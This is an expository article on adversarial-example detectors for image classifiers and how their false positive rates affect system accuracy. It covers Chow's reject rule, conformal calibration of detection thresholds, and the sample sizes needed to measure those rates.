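# Do adversarial-example detectors preserve a classifier's clean accuracy? Measuring and judging false positives

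## What a detector adds to a classifier, and what it can cost

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, for example, it might return "panda" or "gibbon", usually with a probability for every class. An adversarial example is an input to which somebody has deliberately made a small change so that the classifier gets it wrong. An adversarial-example detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that look as though someone has tampered with them. It also mistakenly flags some clean inputs, which are those nobody has tampered with, and clean inputs make up most of what a deployed system receives.

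### One altered photograph

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by altering a photograph of a panda in a way that people can't see. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, gives these figures beside the picture.

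The attack takes a single step. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its answers move away from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction of change that would make the loss larger. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, J the loss and x′ the adversarial example. For the panda they set ε to 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the change is too small to save in such a file. An attack on stored images needs only a slightly larger change. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) rounded their altered images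 to 8-bit values, and one iterative version of the attack still made an ImageNet classifier mislabel all 100 photographs they tried, with changes of about one brightness step in 255.

Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so an ε of 0.007 raises the total by about 1,000 × m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen inside them. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) cites the objection that the ordinary signal also grows with the number of values, so this growth alone cannot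 explain the error.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels altered images correctly, but early attempts to build one had little success. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that no model had yet done this while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, was for a while the leading defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a new attack defeated it within a year. When Metzen and colleagues proposed their detector in 2017, they knew of no effective counter-measure against some of the latest attacks. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gives these failures as the reason some researchers turned to detection.

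Detection also seemed easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to answer a yes-or-no question and does not have to recover the label the image had before the attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls it the "seemingly easier task", with "seemingly" a deliberate choice, since attackers later broke many of the detectors. Early on, Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that a detector might instead seem very hard to train when the alterations are too small to see, but they reported that theirs worked surprisingly well, including on attacks similar to the one they had trained it on, or weaker.

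Making a classifier robust usually means retraining it, and robust classifiers tend to do worse on ordinary images. A detector that leaves the classifier alone seems to avoid this loss altogether, which was another reason detectors were attractive. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared public models on two standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, the undefended models averaged 94.02% clean accuracy and the defended ones 87.72%; on ImageNet, the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. These averages cover different groups of models (12 undefended and 66 defended for CIFAR-10), so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy any single classifier would lose by being defended. The paper still lists detection as one of the three main approaches among practical defences, beside robust training and methods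 that clean up the input.

### The path of an input

Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed, runs the classifier on the original image and again on a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer colour levels or one with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours. Each run produces a list of class probabilities, and the detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and another for the copy. Simplifying a clean image should change the probabilities very little, but simplification undoes many adversarial alterations and so changes the probabilities a lot.

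The detector then compares the score with a threshold. It flags the image if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise, the image passes and the user receives the classifier's label. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.1402 for one CIFAR-10 configuration, and three invented images show what can happen at that threshold.

- A clean cat gets "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.10, then 0.80 and 0.20 after simplification. The score is 0.2 and the image passes.
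- An altered cat gets "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. Simplification brings back "cat" at 0.85 and leaves "dog" at 0.15, the score is 1.6, and the detector flags the image as it should.
- A clean picture of a distant frog gets "frog" 0.70 and "bird" 0.30, which is right. Smoothing wipes out the detail that told the two apart, the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.90, and the score of 1.2 is over the threshold.

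Nobody attacked the frog picture, and the classifier had it right. If the system refuses what it flags, the user still gets no answer.

Other detectors compute the score differently. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and trained it to output the probability that the input is adversarial. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a detector that learns how the classifier's hidden neurons normally respond to natural images. It needs no knowledge of the attacker and can be added to any neural-network classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the detector as a third party in front of the classifier. Feature squeezing has to run the classifier before it can compute a score, which adds computation, but the user sees the same two outcomes.

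Designers have proposed quite different fallbacks for handling flagged inputs. Metzen and colleagues suggested that a semi-autonomous system could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to its base, and an online service that uses flags to identify and block malicious clients. In such a service, a false alarm could count against an honest customer. Some systems can't simply refuse to classify an input. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) contrasts a cloud storage provider, which can decline to classify a picture, with an autonomous vehicle, which may not be able to because the picture could show an important traffic sign. The effect of a given number of false alarms can therefore range from a nuisance to a hazard, depending on the product.

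### Three meanings of "ensemble"

Many proposals combine several models into an "ensemble", a word that covers three arrangements. A false positive has different consequences in each.

Xu and colleagues did not expect an operator to know which attack was coming, so they ran several simplifications side by side, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. Their best CIFAR-10 system used reduced colour depth and two kinds of smoothing, and took the highest of the three scores, so one high score was enough to flag an image. They warned that this may flag more clean images, because the highest score comes from whichever simplification damages a clean image most.

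Some detectors run several classifiers and use their disagreement to flag adversarial inputs. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains a group of models to label clean images correctly and to disagree about randomly perturbed ones, with a parameter λ that sets the balance. For a new image, each model ranks the possible labels, and the system adds up the ranks each label received. The smallest total measures the disagreement, and the system rejects the image if that total exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) compares the raw outputs of just two models, an ordinary classifier and a robust one. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) makes at least three denoised copies of each input, sends every copy to several models, and checks all the predictions for disagreement.

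"The classifier taken alone" is harder to identify in these ensembles, because their members often had a different training objective from the single network they replace. Comparing the ensemble with that network can reveal losses that the ensemble's own figures don't show. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), for example, the ensemble rejects images on which its confidence is low, and it rejected some clean images that an ordinary network labelled correctly and with high confidence.

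*ReabsNet* (2017) uses a "guardian" network to decide how each input is processed. Inputs that look natural go straight to the main classifier, and the rest first go through a modifier, a network that tries to turn adversarial examples back into natural images. A clean image flagged by mistake therefore still gets a label, which may be correct. The accuracy lost to these false positives depends on how well the modifier handles clean images.

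### Measures and test sets

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly on its own. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, including those the classifier would have mislabeled. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh et al. and Xu et al. compute it only over successful attacks, leaving out altered images that failed to fool the classifier. A detector can have both a high detection rate and a high FPR, because the two are measured on different sets of images.

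A detection rate also needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration that a defence is claimed to cover, and it is meaningful only with a stated measure of distance. Under the L∞ measure, ε caps the change to any single value in the image, though the attacker may change all of them. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance between two images, and L0 counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of the size of each change. Fenaux and colleagues followed the public benchmark RobustBench in using an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, roughly eight times the CIFAR-10 figure, reasoning that MNIST images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after a change that large.

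Most published results come from those three image datasets. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the classifiers that Xu and colleagues aimed to protect.

| Test set | What it holds | Classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing | 10 | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour pictures, 32 × 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing | 10 | 94.84% |
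| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation | 1,000 | 68.36% |

MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, and a low false positive rate on its tidy digits is weak evidence about photographs.

### Which accuracy stays the same

Metzen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier to a clean accuracy of 91.3%, then froze its weights and trained the detector on clean images and altered copies. Xu and colleagues, reviewing that design, observed that it does not sacrifice accuracy on legitimate inputs. This is true of the classifier itself, which gives every image the same label as before because its weights are frozen. Other designs can lower the classifier's accuracy. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, which requires training a new model, and mean accuracy fell by 0.2%.

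The user, however, deals with the whole system, which also refuses inputs. If a detector that flags everything is attached to the frozen classifier, the detection rate is 100% and the classifier's clean accuracy is still 91.3%, but the user never receives a label. Under Tramèr's definitions, rejecting an unaltered input is an error. System accuracy, by the same rule, is the share of all clean inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. At an FPR of 5%, the detector refuses 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Whether accuracy is preserved for the user depends on how many of those 500 the classifier would have labelled correctly.

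## Computing accuracy when flagged inputs are refused

The detector removes a correct answer whenever it flags a clean input that the classifier labels correctly. The invented counts below are for 10,000 clean images, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a detector with a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Classifier wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
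| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

If the system refuses every flagged image, users receive 9,200 correct labels, so system accuracy is 92%. The classifier alone would have given them 9,500. The difference is the 300 images that the classifier had right and the detector flagged. In general,

system accuracy = A − B

where A is clean accuracy and B is the share of all clean inputs that are both correctly classified and flagged.

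The 200 flagged errors don't appear in this formula because neither a wrong label nor a refusal counts as correct. Refusing flagged inputs therefore can't raise system accuracy. It leaves system accuracy unchanged only when B is zero, meaning the classifier would have mislabelled every clean input the detector flagged.

### What two published figures can tell

Papers often give A and the false positive rate F without giving B, but A and F still set limits on it. B cannot be larger than F, because it counts only flagged inputs. If the detector flags more clean inputs than the classifier gets wrong, some of the flags must also fall on correct ones. Together these two facts give

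A − F ≤ system accuracy ≤ the smaller of A and 1 − F

(with zero as the lower limit in the unlikely case that F is larger than A).

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave a classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system refuses an image when the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. On 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's accuracy was 93.43% and the false positive rate was 5.55%, both averaged over three training runs, so system accuracy must lie between 87.88% and 93.43%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the figures were 96.13% and 5.13%, which put system accuracy between 91.00% and 94.87%. The system refused more SVHN images than the classifier got wrong, so it must lose at least 1.26 percentage points of accuracy even if it refused every misclassified image.

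These ranges have width only because we don't know which inputs the detector flags. Three cases with A = 95% and F = 5% illustrate this. Accuracy on accepted inputs is system accuracy divided by 1 − F, the share of clean inputs that pass.

| Clean inputs that the detector flags | Correct and flagged (B) | System accuracy | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's errors | 0% | 95% | 100% |
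| A mix unrelated to the errors | 4.75% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Only inputs the classifier has right | 5% | 90% | 94.7% |

The middle row is much closer to the worst case than to the best. If a classifier gets 95% of inputs right and the detector flags inputs regardless of whether they are misclassified, 19 out of 20 flagged inputs will be ones the classifier got right. So for an accurate classifier, subtracting the whole false positive rate from clean accuracy is a sensible first estimate, unless there is evidence that the detector is more likely to flag misclassified inputs.

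Anyone who has measured A and F on the same images can produce this evidence simply by counting the images that are both correctly classified and flagged. When a paper gives neither that count nor accuracy on accepted inputs, Tramèr adds the false positive rate to the test error as part of a pessimistic estimate, and warns that the sum may count some inputs twice.

### Three conventions and three headlines

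Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the classifier's accuracy and the false positive rate separately. This makes sense because the classifier and the detector are separate components, and people who publish detectors seldom know what an operator will do with flagged inputs. If a careful person answers all of those inputs promptly, users may get more accurate answers than the classifier alone would give. But the classifier's accuracy figure would be the same even if the detector flagged every input.

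Another convention computes accuracy only on the accepted inputs. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, call this figure accuracy with rejection. It suits a user who has a label and wants to know how far to trust it, such as a doctor reading a machine's diagnosis. But a system can often improve the figure by refusing more inputs, and at the extreme it could score 100% by answering only one very easy image. Accuracy on accepted inputs therefore means little without the refusal rate.

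System accuracy uses the strictest convention, which counts a refusal as an error. It keeps every clean input in the denominator, so it allows a fair comparison between systems that refuse at different rates, including those that never refuse. But it penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, which is often too harsh.

Familiar terms can also obscure which convention a paper uses. *KoALA* (2025), which describes a detector based on label agreement, counts a clean input as a false positive if the system flags it or passes it with the wrong label. A false positive rate computed from those counts equals one minus system accuracy. For the middle row of the table above, it would be 9.75%, compared with 5% under the usual definition.

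Chen and colleagues published enough data to compute all three headline figures for one real system. They started from a classifier trained on adversarial examples, which explains its modest clean accuracy. Their detector searches for a small change to each image that would alter the classifier's answer, and the system refuses the image if the search finds one. On CIFAR-10, the search can change each colour value by up to about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale. The last column below is accuracy on accepted inputs multiplied by the share of inputs accepted.

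| Test set | Classifier alone | Accepted inputs only | Clean inputs refused | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.81% | 99.60% | 1.99% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 92.58% | 95.86% | 7.34% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.84% | 89.05% | 9.57% | 80.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a user who needs an answer for every input gets a correct one 80.5% of the time with the detector in place. A vendor could also truthfully claim that the detector leaves the classifier's accuracy at 84.84%, or that it raises accuracy to 89.05%.

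The identity also shows how the refusals split between correctly classified images and errors. System accuracy is 4.3 points below clean accuracy, so 4.3% of all clean images were classified correctly but refused. The remaining refusals, 5.3% of all clean images, were errors. About 55% of the refused images were therefore errors, although errors made up only 15% of the test images. The detector refuses errors at a higher rate than correctly classified images, as one would expect of a method that refuses images close to the border between two classes. It still refuses some correctly classified images because they far outnumber the errors.

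The researchers set the detector to refuse about 5% of the clean validation images that the classifier labelled correctly, and it refused 5.1% of such images in the test set. But the false positive rate over all clean images was 9.57%, because the detector also refused about a third of the images that the classifier mislabelled. A reported rate of 5% is therefore unclear unless the paper states which clean images it covers.

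The choice of convention can change which detector looks better. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler rule with the same training method, refusing CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier had low confidence. Its accuracy on accepted inputs was 90.55%, compared with 89.05% for the neighbourhood search. But it refused 13% of the clean images, and its system accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for the neighbourhood search.

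Chen and colleagues combine accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. Their system scores 89.74% on this measure on CIFAR-10. The product of the two figures is easier to interpret, because it is the share of clean inputs that receive a correct answer.

### The reject option and Chow's rule

Researchers studied when a classifier should decline to answer long before adversarial examples. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them blurred or worn. He assigned a weight to each possible consequence of a decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss or, alternatively, the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a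 general relation between the error and rejection rates.

Chow's rule assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer and d to a refusal. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should refuse when 1 − p is greater than d. With a refusal cost of 0.2, it refuses when p is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, in the two-class case, the rule doesn't need the exact probability. At this refusal cost, the classifier answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

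The extremes of d correspond to the reporting conventions. At d = 1, the rule never refuses, because an answer with any chance of being right has a lower expected penalty than a refusal. System accuracy penalises refusals this heavily, so no detector can raise it. At d = 0, a refusal carries no penalty, and the rule refuses whenever there is any doubt. Accuracy on accepted inputs rewards the same behaviour when it is quoted without a refusal rate.

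Most applications lie somewhere between. The cost of a whole system on clean inputs is the share of inputs that it accepts and mislabels, plus d times the share that it refuses. Compared with the classifier alone, the detector removes the cost of the errors it flags and adds d for every flag. It comes out ahead when

(flagged errors) / (all flagged clean inputs) > d

For Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system, the left-hand side is about 0.55, so their detector is a net benefit on clean inputs if a refusal is less than 55% as bad as an error. If a detector's flags are unrelated to the errors of a 95%-accurate classifier, the left-hand side is 0.05, and a refusal would have to be less than 5% as bad as an error. Such a detector may still be worth using, but only because of the attacks it stops.

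It can be hard to choose a value for d. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention cases in which the losses from errors and refusals have different physical units. They compare Chow's approach with two others that don't require d. These two use coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. For a detector running on clean inputs, coverage is 1 − F, and selective risk is one minus accuracy on accepted inputs if all errors count equally. An operator can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

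Franc and colleagues proved that the same strategy is optimal whether the problem is formulated with a penalty for each refusal, a cap on errors or a cap on refusals. The system predicts the label with the lowest expected loss and refuses when that loss is above a threshold. For inputs exactly on the threshold, it may have to choose at random whether to refuse. The three formulations differ only in where they put the threshold. An operator who knows how many refusals the staff can handle, but not what penalty to assign to each one, can therefore cap refusals at that number.

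The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on a neural network with a built-in reject option, treats this curve as the full performance profile of such a system. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use accuracy instead of risk and give the curve's upper limit. A perfect ordering would accept all the correct inputs before any of the errors, so accuracy on accepted inputs would be 100% for any coverage up to A, and A divided by coverage beyond that. With A = 95%, a system that refuses 2% of clean inputs can reach at most 96.9% accuracy on the rest. In the identity, B stays at zero for a system at this limit until it has refused every error.

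According to Rabanser and Papernot, real systems fall below the ceiling partly because some inputs are ambiguous, the classifier has limited capacity, the test sample is finite, and conditions change after training. The reason that matters most for detectors is ranking error, where the score puts some correctly classified inputs behind some misclassified ones. An adversarial-example detector scores signs of tampering rather than the probability of an error, so there is no reason to expect its ranking to be close to perfect. Rescaling the scores won't help. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration which stretches or squeezes a confidence score, while keeping larger values larger, rarely changes the ranking. A detector with a single threshold would flag the same inputs at the same false positive rate.

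### Pricing a refusal by the size of the alteration

Chow's penalty d is the same for every input. Researchers studying adversarial robustness usually count refusing a clean input as a full error but don't penalize refusing an altered one, however small the alteration. Chen and colleagues object to this abrupt change in penalty. In their example, a self-driving system that refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign may not know how to react and may need a person to step in, even though it could perhaps have read the sign correctly.

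They replace the jump with a loss that depends on r, the distance between the altered input and the original, and that never increases as r grows. In the step version, a refusal costs 1 up to a chosen fraction of the perturbation budget ε and nothing beyond it. In the ramp version it costs

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

where a larger t makes the price fall faster. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, refusing an image altered by 2/255 costs 0.75 when t = 1 and 0.32 when t = 4. An unaltered image has r = 0, so on the ramp a refusal of it costs 1 for every t. On clean inputs, then, this scheme agrees with system accuracy.

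The reasoning is that the classifier should be able to label a slightly altered image, whereas a large alteration may make correct labeling impossible and refusal the best option. For each test image, Chen and colleagues looked for the alteration that caused the highest loss, either by getting a wrong label accepted or by causing a heavily penalized refusal. The total robust loss is the average of these worst-case losses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

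CCAT refuses images on which a specially trained classifier has low confidence. On CIFAR-10, its loss was 0.723 when only refusals of clean images were penalized. When refusing images altered by up to 5% of the budget also carried a penalty of 1, the loss rose to 1.000, the worst possible value. Five per cent of that budget is less than half a brightness step, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Chen and colleagues' own system had a loss of 0.433 in both cases.

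On MNIST, CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean test images, but Chen and colleagues made it refuse altered versions of 99.30% of the test images by changing pixel values by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). CCAT's clean refusal rate was therefore a poor guide to how it handled inputs very close to clean ones. These alterations are worst cases found by an attack program, so they don't show that CCAT would refuse images with ordinary camera noise.

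### When a refusal is cheap

Refusing an input does little harm if a competent fallback takes over in time. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists driving, content moderation and access control as possible uses for its detectors, and assumes that the service provider already has a meaningful fallback for refused inputs. The harm from refusals depends mostly on whether that assumption holds, which is more plausible for some of these uses than for others.

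In content moderation, the harm from one refusal depends on how many others there are. When there are few, a picture can usually wait for a reviewer, so each refusal causes only a short delay and a few minutes of work. But suppose a service receives a million clean pictures a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The reviewers then face 50,000 harmless pictures a day. If they can handle only 10,000, the backlog grows by 40,000 a day, and a refusal soon amounts to no answer at all.

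Driving is harder to classify because the harm from a refusal depends on whether a driver can take over in time. Chen and colleagues describe abstaining as often much safer than a wrong decision in a self-driving car, but they also use the refused speed-limit sign as their example of a harmful refusal. If the car hands over to an attentive driver with ten seconds to spare, the refusal does little harm. If nobody is ready to take over and the sign is already close, the car must assume a speed limit, and a bad assumption does the same harm as a misread sign.

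In access control, whether a refusal is better than an error depends on who is at the door. An employee is locked out whether the system refuses to classify her face or mistakes her for a stranger. If the person is a stranger, refusing is much better than wrongly recognising an employee. Unlike a single accuracy figure, which treats all these mistakes alike, the general form of Chow's rule allows a different loss for each kind. It refuses when the expected loss of the best available answer is higher than the loss from refusing.

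When the fallback supplies a label, some refused inputs still get a correct answer, so A − B is the lowest accuracy the complete system can have on clean inputs.

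## Setting the threshold and measuring the false positive rate

System accuracy depends on the false positive rate, which depends on where the operator puts the threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer clean inputs but also lets more adversarial examples through. The standard way to set it needs only clean data:

1. Set aside clean inputs that played no part in training or tuning the classifier or the detector, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
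2. Run the detector on the calibration set and record the scores.
3. Choose a target rate α and put the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores, so that a share α of them lie above it.
4. Keep the threshold fixed and count the flags in the test set. The flagged share is the measured FPR.

### A detector with a 2% target

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies this procedure to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. The detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce a larger model's internal values using only a few active features at a time. The researchers inserted one with 32,768 features into the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They compared the features' responses to 800 clean and 100 adversarial images and kept the 256 features whose responses increased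 most on the adversarial images.

The model represents a picture as image tokens, which correspond roughly to patches. SAEgis counts how many of the 256 features are active on each token, then averages the counts over all tokens to get the picture's score.

The SAEgis researchers used adversarial examples to choose the detector's features but only clean images to set its threshold, because nobody knows in advance which attacks a deployed system will face. For a target false positive rate of α = 0.02, they set the threshold at the 98% quantile of the scores of 100 clean images, then tested the detector on another 100 clean images and 100 adversarial ones. They did this for each of three datasets, two of everyday pictures and one of medical images. The researchers say the procedure ensures that the detector falsely flags at most a share α of clean samples.

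Suppose the threshold is the third-highest score among 100 clean calibration images. Two of those images score above it, which meets a 2% target, but the false positive rate on new images is likely to be higher. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it if it lands in the top three. The chance of a false positive is therefore 3/101, or 2.97%, almost 50% above the target. Software that sets the threshold by interpolating between neighbouring scores gives nearly the same result.

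### The conformal correction

The remedy is to count the new image as part of the ranking. It comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that turn the scores of any model into statements with a statistical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new input x a p-value. If high scores are the suspicious ones, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

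where n is the number of calibration inputs. The detector flags x when p(x) is at most α. With 100 calibration images and α = 0.02, it flags an image only if no more than one calibration image scores as high. The threshold moves up from the third-highest calibration score to the second-highest, and the chance of a false positive falls to 2/101, or 1.98%.

The threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The average FPR is exactly α if α(n + 1) is a whole number and no scores tie, and slightly lower otherwise. With a 2% target and 99 calibration images, for example, it is exactly 2% if no scores tie. If α(n + 1) is less than 1, the detector can't flag anything, so a 2% target needs at least 49 calibration images and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

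The guarantee requires nothing of the detector's quality, and even a detector that scores at random satisfies it. But it does require the following:

- New clean inputs must come from the same source as the calibration inputs. A change in the data after launch breaks this condition.
- The scoring rule must be final before calibration. If the detector has already learned from the calibration images, their scores may look unusually normal, which puts the threshold too low for new images.
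- The calibration inputs must really be clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that stray outliers usually push the threshold up, so the real FPR falls below the target and the detector misses more of what it should catch. The opposite can happen if the outliers score lower than normal data, as inputs from a deliberate attacker might.

### What one calibration set can guarantee

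The correction makes the FPR right on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true FPR across such sets, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k) when no scores tie. The table applies this distribution to a 2% target.

| Calibration images | Threshold | Average FPR | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2nd-highest score | 1.98% | 0.4% to 4.7% |
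| 1,000 | 20th-highest score | 2.00% | 1.3% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 200th-highest score | 2.00% | 1.8% to 2.2% |

About 40% of 100-image calibration sets give a true FPR above 2% even after the correction, compared with about 68% without it.

More traffic doesn't average out an unlucky calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that all new inputs are compared with the same calibration scores, so if those scores are low by chance, every new input looks more suspicious than it should. If the resulting threshold is too low, a service will still be flagging too many clean pictures after processing a million.

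A lower target FPR requires more calibration inputs for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the FPR is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target FPR. A 1% target therefore needs about ten times as many inputs as a 10% target. Even with 1,600 inputs, they found it quite possible for a 1% target to produce a true FPR above 1.5%.

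*DetectViT* (2026), which describes a detector of hidden triggers in image models, reports that the detector's FPR varied noticeably when calibrated on 16 images and negligibly with 32 or 64. Sets this small cannot guarantee a 2% FPR. With 64 images, the conformal threshold is the highest calibration score, and the true FPR still has a 7% chance of exceeding 4%.

An operator may want 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 2%, rather than an FPR that only averages 2%. This requires at least 149 calibration images. With 100, even if the threshold is the highest calibration score, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the true FPR is above 2%. With 1,000, the threshold would have to be the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th-highest, which lowers the average FPR to 1.3% but lets more attacks through.

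These calculations assume that the operator fixed the target before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues also provide a bound that covers every threshold at once, so an operator can choose one after seeing the scores, but this bound is more conservative. In their example with 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038, so the input would no longer count as suspicious at a 3% target.

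### Measuring the rate on untouched images

The target α is only an intention, and the second clean set shows what the detector does. Suppose it flags 18 of 500 clean test images. The estimate is 3.6%, but another 500 images would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is now the number of test images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 flags in 500, it runs from about 2.3% to 5.6%. The result is consistent with a true rate of 2.5% or of 5%, which for a service with a million clean pictures a day is the difference between 25,000 and 50,000 false alarms.

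A detector that flags no clean images in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent clean images is (1 − F)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. Seeing no flags in 100 images rules out only rates above about 3%, and it takes about 150 images without a flag to support a claim of 2% or less. Measuring a rate near 2% to within ±0.5 percentage points takes about 3,000 images. Near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, are not independent, so a test set that contains them needs more images for the same precision.

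SAEgis had 100 clean test images per dataset. Its researchers report precision, the share of flagged images that were adversarial, and recall, which is the detection rate. Together with the size of the test set, these give the number of false positives:

false positives = detected attacks × (1 − precision) / precision

On the medical images, the version of SAEgis that averages scores from three layers of the model detected 91 of 100 adversarial images made with a method called M-Attack, at a precision of 94.7%. It must therefore have flagged 5 clean images, an FPR of 5%. The 95% interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, which is above the 2% target, but it accounts only for random variation in the test set. The choice of calibration images also affects the FPR. A detector whose threshold is the third-highest of 100 calibration scores will flag 5 or more of 100 new clean images from the same source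 about 22% of the time. So the result is compatible with a detector that works as designed, and 100 images are too few to tell whether the true rate is 2% or 5%.

### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

Many papers summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores above a randomly chosen clean input, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Researchers can use it to compare scoring rules before choosing a threshold.

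For the same reason, an operator can't use AUROC to predict how many clean inputs the detector will flag. Changing the threshold can move a detector's FPR from 1% to 30% without changing its AUROC. Detectors with the same AUROC can also have different detection rates at the same FPR. The three invented detectors below all have an AUROC of 0.95.

| How the scores fall | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
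|---|---|---|
| 95% of adversarial examples score above every clean input, and the other 5% below every clean input | 95% | 95% |
| Clean and adversarial scores follow two bell curves of equal width | 50% | 75% |
| Every adversarial example scores above 95% of clean inputs and below the other 5% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the detector rates a few unusual clean inputs as more likely to be adversarial than any actual attack. It is the best choice for an operator who can tolerate a 5% false positive rate, but it is unsuitable if the limit is 1%.

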